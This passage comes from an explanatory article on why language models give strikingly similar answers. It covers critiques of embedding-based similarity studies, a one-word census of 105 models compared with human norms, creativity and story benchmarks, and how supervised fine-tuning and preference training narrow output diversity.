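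The amount of repetition depends partly on what counts as an idea. The river answers in the new set made 49 distinct points about time, for example that no moment can be kept, so they vary more if the point counts as well as the image. The identification of rivers seems reliable. A second instance of a language model, which saw only the text, agreed on whether a river was present for all 100 of the new answers it checked and for 98 of 100 original ones.

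Time also draws unusually repetitive answers. For twelve topics, the critics had the model assign one core idea to each of 100 answers. The most common idea accounted for about 72% of the answers for change and 68% for time, but only 24% for food and 23% for nature. An ensemble would have a much more varied pool of metaphors to choose from if the topic were nature.

The revised study describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". This describes the plot accurately but does not establish how many ideas there are. An appendix still refers to a "dichotomy" between the river and the weaver.

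### The choice of baseline

Jiang and colleagues judged whether their similarity scores were high by comparing them with scores for pairs of answers to different prompts, which were typically between 0.1 and 0.2. The critics repeated this measurement and found a median of about 0.11, with 99.95% of pairs scoring below 0.8.

They object that almost any answers would pass this test. Their example is a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air, which differ in both topic and format. Compared with that pair, any two sensible answers to the same prompt will look alike, whether people or models wrote them.

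Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline made of pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They looked for these pairs in the original study's answers in two ways. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 sort the answers by core idea. For 50 prompts, they used software to cluster the answers' embeddings, then compared answers from different clusters.

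| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, as Jiang and colleagues reported | not given | 81% | 61% |

Two answers can therefore score above 0.8 without sharing an idea. Still, the pairs in the last row score above that threshold about twice as often as pairs from different clusters and three times as often as pairs with different labels. The critics accept that this gap is real but smaller than the original comparison made it appear.

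The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often ideas repeat. Let w be the share of all same-prompt pairs that express the same idea, and suppose that every one of these scores above 0.8. If the remaining pairs pass 20% of the time, then:

w + 0.20 × (1 − w) = 0.61

This gives w = 0.51. Using the clusters' rate of 32% instead gives 0.43. Some pairs that share an idea must score below 0.8, so the true share would be higher than either number. The comparison behind these estimates is imperfect, because the 61% comes from a run with different sampling settings, described below, and the critics had answers from only some of the models. The estimates also do not separate repetition within a model from similarity between models.

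That distinction is crucial for ensembles. Under the stricter baseline, different ideas score 0.70 to 0.72. The four large models above have an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 with themselves, well above that baseline, but only 0.75 to 0.81 with each other. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.75, are not far above the baseline. Two models could reach that average by agreeing on some prompts and differing on others, so the average doesn't show how often they agree. The study's abstract emphasizes similarity between models more than repetition within them, but the study's similarity scores are stronger evidence for the repetition.

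Models wrote all the answers in the stricter baseline, so if they share a way of writing about a given topic, their answers will score as more similar than people's would, even when the ideas differ. The critics looked for an effect of style by comparing answers to unrelated prompts. Pairs from one model scored 0.111 and pairs from two models scored 0.109, so a model's own style adds almost nothing to the score when the topics differ, though it may still add something when the topic is the same.

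The baseline also varies widely from prompt to prompt, so no single threshold can suit them all. In the cluster version, the typical similarity between different groups of answers ranged from 0.26 to 0.90, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 prompts. The revised study acknowledges that the figure for unrelated pairs is "not a matched baseline".

### How many models supply the closest answers

Jiang and colleagues also measured similarity between models without using a threshold. For each prompt, they pooled the 1,250 answers from the main models, found the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had produced them. If each model's answers were distinct from the others', all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about 8 models, and for some prompts from more than 10.

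Schaeffer and colleagues consider this the study's best-designed measurement, but they point out that it gives only one end of the scale. At the other end, the models would be so thoroughly mixed that knowing which one wrote an answer told you nothing. A given model would then be missing from 50 randomly drawn answers with a probability of about 0.125, so the expected number of models is:

25 × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 21.9

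The observed figure of 8 is closer to 1, the figure for separate models, than to 22, the figure for full mixing, although Jiang and colleagues took it as a sign of strong convergence. The critics call 22 a rough guide because the 50 most similar answers are not a random draw.

Another reason not to read 8 as a score out of 22 is that strong repetition within a single model can hide similarity between models. A model that returned the same sentence 50 times would fill the whole set by itself, even if the other 24 models all returned that sentence with one word changed. The count also ignores the other 1,200 answers, which may be varied or may repeat the same idea in looser wording. It does show that near-identical answers often come from several different models, but not how often that happens across the whole pool, which someone building an ensemble would need to know.

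### The missing human comparison

Neither group measured how varied people's answers to these prompts would be. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the river metaphor therefore has two possible explanations. Models may have collapsed onto one image, or they may be reproducing a human habit, as writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The identical replies are ambiguous in the same way, because people asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a" will often give the same word too.

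The critics tried to collect human answers to three prompts from crowdworkers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and discarded them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) has since compared human and model answers in several languages, and found that answers from nearly all pairs of models were more alike than answers from pairs of people.

The gap matters for Jiang and colleagues' worry that people who rely on models will come to think and write more alike. Supporting that claim would require showing that models are less varied than the people whose writing they influence. The gap doesn't affect the limit on ensembles, which doesn't depend on how people behave. If ten models all offer the river as a metaphor, the user has only one metaphor, even if ten poets would have done the same. Human variety does matter in a uniqueness task with human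 opponents, because their answers determine which of the models' answers are rare.

### Whether the remedy has to come from training

Jiang and colleagues also tried to make the answers more varied by drawing tokens with min-p sampling, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. They set the fraction to 0.1, so if the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, min-p discards all tokens below 0.05. When no token is very likely, the cut-off drops and more tokens remain. This is meant to allow a high temperature without producing nonsense, and the researchers raised the temperature to 2.

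Even so, 81% of the pairs scored above 0.7 and 61% above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded from this, as quoted by their critics, that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". If they are right, users could not fix the problem themselves, and the companies that train models would have to.

The critics reply that the failure of one sampling method doesn't show that other methods, or prompts, would fail too. They add that Jiang and colleagues never showed that a change in training would help. They also doubt that min-p was a fair test. An earlier critique led by Schaeffer reanalysed human ratings released by min-p's inventors and found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. If min-p doesn't generally increase variety, its failure here is uninformative. In the critics' own experiment, prompts that asked for originality did raise the measured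 diversity.

The critics are right on logic alone. The paraphrase test doesn't justify the original conclusion either, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to preserve each prompt's meaning, and a paraphrase with the same meaning adds no instruction to give an unusual answer. In the revised version, Jiang and colleagues now describe training as "another crucial component" of a solution, list further sampling methods as future work, and acknowledge that they haven't established what causes the similarity.

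### What would settle the dispute

Both groups found about the same amount of repetition within models. The critics tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out after the original experiments. Two metaphors from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805 across twelve topics, in line with the original report. Topic averages ranged from 0.741 for food to 0.854 for time. Newer models therefore repeat themselves too, and the dispute is over how much of the similarity reflects repeated ideas.

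To answer that, researchers would need a measure validated against people's judgements. Changing the embedding model is unlikely to be enough. Qiu and colleagues tested three on 500 pairs of answers to Infinity-Chat prompts, and embedding similarity was related to their other measures in much the same way each time. Their comparison with human ratings covered only 90 pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues want people to rate the similarity of many answers to each of a wide range of real prompts. Researchers could then use those ratings to choose a measure and set its threshold. Asking a language model for the ratings would be quicker, but the critics consider it circular because models tend to favour text that resembles their own.

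The study would also need people's answers to the same prompts, with checks that they wrote the answers themselves. It should report how common the most frequent idea is and how many rare ideas there are, because a pool with one dominant idea and a pool of mild variations can both have an average similarity of 0.8.

Researchers could test ensembles more simply by having people count the distinct ideas in two sets of answers, ten from one model and one from each of ten models, using the same prompts and sampling settings. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor their critics ran that comparison.

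## Model answers set beside human answers

The *Artificial Hivemind* study did not settle how far its embedding scores reflected repeated ideas, or whether people's answers would have been just as repetitive. Parikh's one-word census, the source of the 95% figure for "oak", helps with both. Each answer is a single word, so software can check whether two answers match without an embedding model. Psychologists have also already recorded how people answer many of the same questions.

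### The one-word census

Parikh sent 96 prompts, including the tree question, to each of the 105 models eight times and received about 78,000 valid answers. Every prompt except "Pick a word" names a category, such as trees, painters or virtues. Before counting the answers, the software merged plurals with their singulars and combined variant spellings of the same word.

In 28 of the 96 categories, the most common answer made up at least 80% of all answers. "Sahara" made up 99% of the answers for deserts, "Everest" 96% for mountains and "hammer" 95% for tools. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. The lowest share was for virtues, where "honesty" led with 23%.

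When free to pick any word, the models said "serendipity" 46% of the time. The next most common word, "apple", made up 5% of answers. The 816 answers included 122 different words, so the models do produce rare ones, but two answers drawn at random would both be "serendipity" about one time in five.

Parikh checked several simple explanations for this concentration. Small and unusual models did not cause it, since "serendipity" made up 49% of answers from the 87 models by major labs and only 28% from the other 18. The one-word limit did not explain it either, because the models still named an oak first 95% of the time when Parikh asked for a tree without limiting the length. Painters were an exception, with "Picasso" leading when the models had to give one word and Vincent van Gogh leading when they didn't. The models also weren't simply giving the most common words. "Potato" is more frequent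 than "carrot" in English text, yet only 4 of 828 vegetables were potatoes.

Models that avoid the modal answer mostly agree on an alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, Tesla 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and broccoli 83% of the vegetables other than carrots. Some of these percentages rest on few answers. Carrots made up 92% of the vegetables, which leaves about 66 other answers, and eight or nine models that never said "carrot" could have produced them all. Still, anyone who filters the modal answer out of an ensemble's pool should expect a new modal answer to replace it.

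### Differences between models

To measure how unusual each model's answers are, Parikh uses *answer-choice surprisal*. The surprisal of a single answer is:

surprisal = −log₂((c + 1) ÷ (N + V))

Here c is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and V is the number of different answers in the category. Adding 1 to c keeps the result finite when no other model gave the answer. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as common among the other models. Suppose the other models gave 832 answers naming ten kinds of tree, and 790 of those answers were "oak". "Oak" would score 0.09 bits, and a tree no other model named would score 9.7. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

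Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Models from the leading US labs averaged 1.54 and those from Chinese labs 1.59, so both groups stayed close to the common answers. Models that hobbyists and small companies had tuned for a particular persona averaged 2.50. Twenty-seven of the 105 models never gave a unique answer.

A model can get a high score by consistently giving an answer other than the modal one or by spreading its answers widely. Claude Fable 5 did the first, naming gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. WizardLM-2, one of the persona-tuned group, does the second, and its score fell from 3.04 to 0.94, the lowest of all, when Parikh repeated the census with greedy decoding. In an ensemble, a model like Fable 5 reliably adds a different answer, but only one per question, while a model like WizardLM-2 can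 supply many different answers by itself if the user keeps asking.

Some unusual answers are wrong. Parikh checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 gave and found that 15 were valid. Most of the other seven didn't fit the category, as when Phi-4 gave "barometer" as a type of weather.

Users cannot always control variety through temperature. In the greedy test, 47 of the 105 models returned answers as varied as before, which suggests that their providers ignore the setting. These include every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

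Reasoning makes answers more conventional. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and 25 of the models in the census let users turn this off. Those 25 averaged 1.54 bits with their default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off, and 22 of them became less conventional. The difference of 0.56 bits means the default answers were about one and a half times as common among other models as the answers given with reasoning off. Turning reasoning off may therefore help anyone collecting varied one-word answers, although the census doesn't show whether this also works for longer creative writing.

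Two models that share a base model can differ greatly. DeepSeek v3-0324 scored 1.61 and its descendant v3.2 scored 3.23, a gap that Parikh attributes to training after the base model. Most related models are more alike. For 56 of the 93 models with at least one relative in the census, the model with the most similar off-modal answers came from the same family. The expected number in Parikh's simulations was 43 if relatives had nothing in common beyond how often and how far each differs from the modal answer. Choosing ensemble members from different families should therefore help a little.

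### People's answers to the same categories

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with people, using norms that psychologists published in 2004. The norms came from American undergraduates, who listed as many members of each category as they could. Parikh used the first item on each person's list.

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. "Oak" was the first tree named by 31% of people and in 95% of the models' answers. The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of people but in only 3 of 828 model answers.

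The clearest exception was countries. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models named it only twice in 820 answers, and the rest were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others. A group of people can therefore be more uniform than the models when the question relates to something they have in common.

These averages count eight answers from each model but only one from each person, so Parikh also ran a fairer comparison that used only each model's most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the people's, and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

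The share of respondents who give the most common answer sets a minimum and a maximum for how often two respondents would agree. If that share is m, two randomly chosen respondents match with a probability of at least m², because both may give the top answer, and at most m, because no other answer is more common. Averaged over the 14 categories, two models would match at least 56% of the time and two people at most 34%, so a second person is much more likely than a second model to add a new answer.

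Several differences between the two sets of data make the exact numbers uncertain. People who expect to write a long list may begin it differently from someone asked for one word. Models also agree more in the shared categories, where their most common answer took 69% on average, than in the median category overall, where it took 58%. Wording affects the answers too. Models said "diamond" 30% of the time when asked for "a gemstone", but 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone", the phrase in the human norms. For the six categories with different wording, Parikh used a rerun with the psychologists' phrasing on 44 models. The narrow human sample probably works in the other direction by making human answers look more alike, since people of more varied ages and nationalities would probably give more varied answers.

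Other comparisons suggest that the gap isn't just a product of Parikh's procedure. *Subcategory vs category fluency* (2026) compared people's lists with lists from one language model. For foods, people listed strawberries, pineapples, figs, apricots and other fruits, while the only fruits the model listed were apples and bananas. In NoveltyBench, eight people's answers were more varied than eight samples from a leading model.

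Of the models' votes, 92% went to answers that some person had also given. The models gave a narrow selection of the human answers, and their top answer matched people's in only 5 of the 14 categories. In a game like Scattergories, "orange" is therefore a good choice against players who copy from chatbots but a poor one against students.

### Creativity tests

*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) uses three tests that psychologists designed to measure creative thinking. The Alternative Uses Task asks for as many creative uses as possible for an everyday object, such as a fork. Forward Flow gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to twenty more, each the next word that comes to mind. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

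The figures below come from the preprint of *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025). The researchers tested 22 models and recruited 114 people online, 12 of whom they dropped as suspected bots. For the main comparison they kept seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models could not inflate the similarity.

Originality and variability were both computed from embeddings. Originality measures one participant's answers, for example by how far the proposed uses are from the object in meaning. Variability is the average cosine distance between the full answers of two people, or of two models, to the same prompt.

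| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The models matched or beat people on originality in two of the three tests, but their answers resembled one another much more than people's did. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, a random pair of people is further apart than a random pair of models about 94% of the time for an effect of 2.2, and about 84% of the time for an effect of 1.4.

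High originality and low variability can occur together because originality is scored one participant at a time. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case on the test that asks for ten unrelated nouns. GPT-4 scored above the human average, but its successor GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists.

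Because embeddings reflect form as well as meaning, Wenger and Kenett tried to remove differences in style. They reworded the instructions for the Alternative Uses Task until the models' suggestions were about as short as people's, then compared only the one-word suggestions. The distance was now 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people, with an effect size of 1.1. That is still large, but the gap had shrunk from 0.28 to 0.14, so much of the headline effect of 2.2 probably comes from how the models phrase their suggestions. The test with ten nouns has a fixed format, which makes its effect of 1.4 easier to trust.

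Language models may have written some of the online participants' answers, so the researchers compared them with answers that people had given in person before chatbots became common. The older answers were somewhat more varied on the Alternative Uses Task and somewhat less varied on the other two, so the human answers seem sound.

Wenger and Kenett also tested whether answers vary more when the models come from different developers. Five Llama models, all from Meta, had an average distance of 0.441 on ten objects, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Parikh's data do show similarities between models in the same family, but in rare answers, which have little effect on an average distance.

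Changing the general instructions that accompany each prompt had more effect. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score, the distance between models on the Alternative Uses Task rose from 0.459 to 0.576, which closes about two-fifths of the gap with people. The researchers call the improvement slight, but it is many times larger than the gain from mixing developers. Part of it may come from having any unusual instruction, since telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492. Raising the temperature worked less well. It made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*).

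In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger advises people who want an original idea to brainstorm with a diverse group of people rather than rely on AI. The results support that advice with respect to variety. They are weaker evidence on whether to use several models or one, because the researchers didn't compare how much answers differ between models with how much they differ when the same model answers repeatedly.

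### Stories

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared short stories by humans and models, using 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories in response to one another's suggestions. For each prompt they selected two human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. The two were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither author was likely to have influenced the other. Ten models each wrote two stories for every prompt.

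The researchers measured similarity with triplets rather than a scale. A judge reads a reference story and two candidates, all from the same prompt, and decides which candidate has the more similar narrative. Two people judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86% of them. When the reference was by a model and the candidates were by a person and a different model, the judges picked the other model's story 91% of the time.

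To cover all the models, Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 break each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and compared embeddings of those summaries. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. Each model's self-similarity score is how often the method picked the model's second story, rather than a story by someone else, as more similar to its first. A score of 50% would mean a model's two stories are no more alike than stories by different writers.

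Most models scored between 80% and 90%, so each tends to tell its own version of a story. This favors ensembles more than the other results do, because a second model usually adds more than a second attempt by the first. But the test only ranks the candidates and doesn't show how large the difference is, so two stories that are easy to tell apart may still have much the same plot.

For people, the figure was 30.8%. The judge usually found a model's story closer to a given human story than the other human story was. Thennal D K and Hatzel think this happens because the leading models write something like the average of the human stories. Geometry makes that plausible. If human stories are points scattered around a centre, at an average squared distance of d from it, then two independent human stories are an average squared distance of 2d apart, while a story at the centre is an average squared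 distance of only d from the human stories. A model that always wrote the central story would therefore resemble each human author more than the other authors do on average, even though its own stories would all be the same.

The comparison between groups of models fits this account. Among the four most advanced models, judges preferred the second human story to a model's story in only 6.8% of triplets. The figure was 21.6% in a group of mid-sized open models and 50% in a group of small ones, whose stories didn't particularly resemble either human story. These figures include only the triplets on which the automated judge, GPT-5, was most confident.

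The researchers also tried to make the models' stories differ more. The models in each group took turns, and each had to write a story as different as possible from all the earlier ones for the prompt, which it could see. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories were still closer to each other than to the human ones. Triplets measure only relative similarity, so the stories might all have become more varied without the results showing it.

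Stories from different models also share many details. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models and five prompts for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They found that 11 words occur in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between models. The words include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the professions "clockmaker" and "librarian". An editor who collected stories from all four models would get different narratives with much the same characters.

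### Interface designs

The pattern extends beyond prose. In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen recent models to design web pages, such as a dashboard for tracking a queue of patients. Each of the 80 tasks had two briefs that shared a goal but differed in the type of business and the content. A group of human designers worked from the same 160 briefs. Software scored how different two designs were by matching up their sections and comparing their colours. On a separate set of 100 pairs, the software gave a higher difference score to a pair that people considered distinct than to a pair they did not about 85% of the time.

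Designs by different models for the same brief differed by an average of 0.592, compared with 0.764 between a human design and a model's. The models' designs were good as well as similar. Every model met more than 90% of the requirements in its briefs, and the best met 99.2%, compared with 98.0% for the human designers.

The benchmark also measures creative range, which is how much a designer's work changes between the two briefs for a task. Models averaged 0.581 and people 0.902. Even a model's pages for two unrelated tasks differed by only 0.811.

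Both human figures are imperfect measures for someone building an ensemble. The 0.764 comes from pairing people with models, so it shows that human designs differ from the models' but not that they differ from one another. The 0.902 may compare work by two different designers, whereas each model is compared only with itself. The designers also adapted examples from online galleries, which the models could not consult. All the researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design. The comparisons among the models don't depend on the human designs, but they do depend on the researchers' own scoring method.

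In those comparisons, GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from other models' designs (0.646) but had the narrowest creative range (0.472). Across the fifteen models, the two scores were almost uncorrelated. A model whose designs resemble one another can therefore still add variety to an ensemble.

### Whether newer models are more alike

If models were converging over time, ensembles of newer models would yield less variety than ensembles of older ones. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for this trend in 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the Alternative Uses Task for ten objects and 100 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat, once per prompt.

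Patel and colleagues divided the releases into nine consecutive periods and measured the embedding distance between models from different providers within each period. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat prompts. To keep providers with many models from dominating the results, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period. The trend was downward every time for both sets of prompts.

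The direction is therefore unlikely to depend on which models the researchers picked, but part of the fall may reflect the form of the answers. Patel and colleagues turned each list of uses into a single vector and didn't control for length. In Wenger and Kenett's preprint, instructions that produced wordier suggestions lowered the distance between models by about 0.03. If newer models write longer lists, length could explain some of the drop of 0.1 on the Alternative Uses Task and all of the much smaller drop on the Infinity-Chat prompts. Qiu and colleagues' comparison of models from 2024 to 2026 is similarly ambiguous because the distance between whole responses fell while the distance between matched sentences grew.

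Parikh's exact matching avoids this problem and gives less uniform results. Across 58 models from six major providers, later releases tended to have lower surprisal, with a rank correlation of −0.27, where −1 would mean every release was more conventional than the one before. But providers sell models in several tiers, from small and fast to large and expensive, and the mix of tiers in the census changes over time. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which is not statistically significant.

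That average combines opposite trends. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time. Gemini's scores, for example, fell from 2.11 bits for 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash, and they also fell among the Flash models alone. Claude's scores fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, but several later models were less conventional, including Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Leaving Claude out makes the trend significant again, at −0.40 within tiers. Parikh warns that this result is exploratory because the decision to exclude Claude was made after seeing the data.

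Patel and colleagues also compare models with others released around the same time, while Parikh compares each model with all the others in the census, whatever their age. If one provider's new models moved closer to the common answers while another provider's moved away, the whole group of current models might not become more alike. Patel and colleagues did not separate models by size, so a changing mix of tiers may also have affected their trend.

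The evidence suggests some convergence at most of the large providers, but not a general law. The choice of models for an ensemble now matters about as much as their age. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.19 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, a gap almost as large as Gemini's total decline.

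## Why models converge on the same answers

The census does not explain why each model puts so much probability on one answer, or why models from separate companies put it on the same one. Researchers can study the first question by tracking an answer's probability through training, because a few projects publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage. The most useful are OLMo and Tülu, both from the Allen Institute for AI, though Tülu 3 starts from a base model made by Meta. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini publish nothing comparable, so findings from these projects apply to their models only by analogy.

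### What the base model already prefers

Base models don't reliably answer questions, so they are hard to compare with assistants. Parikh compared them in two ways, first by collecting 20 completions for each of the 96 census prompts. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the 105-model panel's most common answer only 23% of the time. Its answers had an average entropy of 3.19 bits per category, equivalent to about nine equally common answers.

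For the second method, Parikh took the panel's six or so most common answers in each category and, instead of sampling, read off the probability that each base model assigned to each answer. The base models ranked the panel's modal answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% for a random ranking. So the assistants' most common answer is usually the most probable candidate before any post-training, but by a modest margin. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the modal answer held an average of 44% of the candidates' combined probability. The test covers only words that assistants often give, so a base model might assign a higher probability to some other word.

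In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) showed that a few words of context can make a base model repetitive. They asked three base models for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, 100 times per topic. When the prompt was only the start of a sentence introducing a metaphor, the completions varied, comparing time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, as a chatbot might. With this addition, 87% of the Llama 3.1 8B base model's metaphors for time compared it to a river. Showing the models three well-known metaphors first also made their answers more alike.

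Some of a base model's variety may therefore come from uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing. The start of a sentence about time could belong to a poem, a joke or a school exercise, and each would continue differently. A cheerful offer of help rules out most of these. If so, post-training narrows the answers partly by settling what kind of text the model should write.

### Fine-tuning on example answers

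Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Parikh ran the census on the checkpoints after each stage and scored them by answer-choice surprisal, which is lower when the other models often give the same answer. The table also shows, in brackets, how often each checkpoint gave the panel's most common answer.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
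|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

Supervised fine-tuning was the largest step each time. It accounts for 92% of the total fall in surprisal for OLMo 3.1 32B and 81% for OLMo 3 7B, while Tülu moved slightly away from the common answers after fine-tuning. These shares are somewhat too high, because part of the first step is learning to name a tree when asked for one. The ranking test avoids that problem. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left the order of the answers much the same, with the modal answer still first in 68% of categories, but raised that answer's share of the candidates' probability from 44% to 58%.

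"Serendipity" fits this pattern less neatly. Parikh prompted each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times. The base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, so its probability there was probably below about 1.5%, though not necessarily zero. After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, then fell to 7% and 2% in the later stages.

Fortier and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences that the base model already has. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples that included no metaphor writing, plus 30 metaphors that avoided the five test topics and the images the models tend to use for them. This taught the model the format without suggesting any answers, but it still came to prefer one image for each topic except hope.

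Next they added a single metaphor for each topic, to see whether the model would copy it. The effect depended on how common the image had been before:

| Image used in the added example | Share of new metaphors using it |
|---|---|
| The most common image | 48% to 92% |
| The sixth most common image | 1% to 12% |
| An implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich | The model did not learn it |

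After fine-tuning on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up shows that this is too strong, because the model did learn the sandwich image when the training set contained five to seven copies of the example. Commercial training sets have millions of examples and could easily repeat a phrase that often. The safer conclusion is that a model needs more repetition to adopt a new favourite than to strengthen an existing one. The experiment also used only one small model. The image that dominated in the base model did not always dominate after fine-tuning, so a base model may have several images that could become dominant.

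Supervised fine-tuning need not reduce variety if the examples are varied. It rewards a model for giving the example answers a high probability, so in the ideal case the model reproduces the mix of answers in the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models can end up less or more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct either error.

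*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the output diversity of three versions of OLMo 3 7B that share a base model. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and continued with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. RL-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average embedding distance between them. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

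| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure of −38 is measured from the base model, but Instruct was trained from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62%. The second round of fine-tuning therefore restored some variety, probably because its examples came from more sources. This fits the view that the data matters more than the method, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning.

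Some of the lost variety was not useful, because base models make many mistakes and different mistakes count as diversity. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on six tasks with checkable answers, using only correct outputs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety was among valid answers. Less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For stories, the effective number of distinct outputs, measured by the Vendi Score, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a language model judge preferred the new stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons.

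The same study found that preventing the Think models from reasoning before they answered did not generally restore diversity, though their stories became slightly more varied. This complicates the census's finding that models give less conventional answers with reasoning turned off. Both results can be true, because Parikh measured how unusual an answer is among all models, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how much one model's answers differ from each other.

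### Preference training

Developers often do preference training in two steps. They first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses receive high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting version, called the reference model. OLMo and Tülu use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum in theory.

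That optimum is easy to derive. For a given prompt, let q(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y, p(y) its probability after training, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if p and q are identical and grows as they move apart. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to p(y) must be the same for every answer:

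r(y) − β ln(p(y)/q(y)) − β = constant

Solving for p(y) gives:

p(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this solution is unique and notes that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak because that probability can still be far too small for anyone to see the answer.

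The formula becomes more informative when it compares two answers, a and b:

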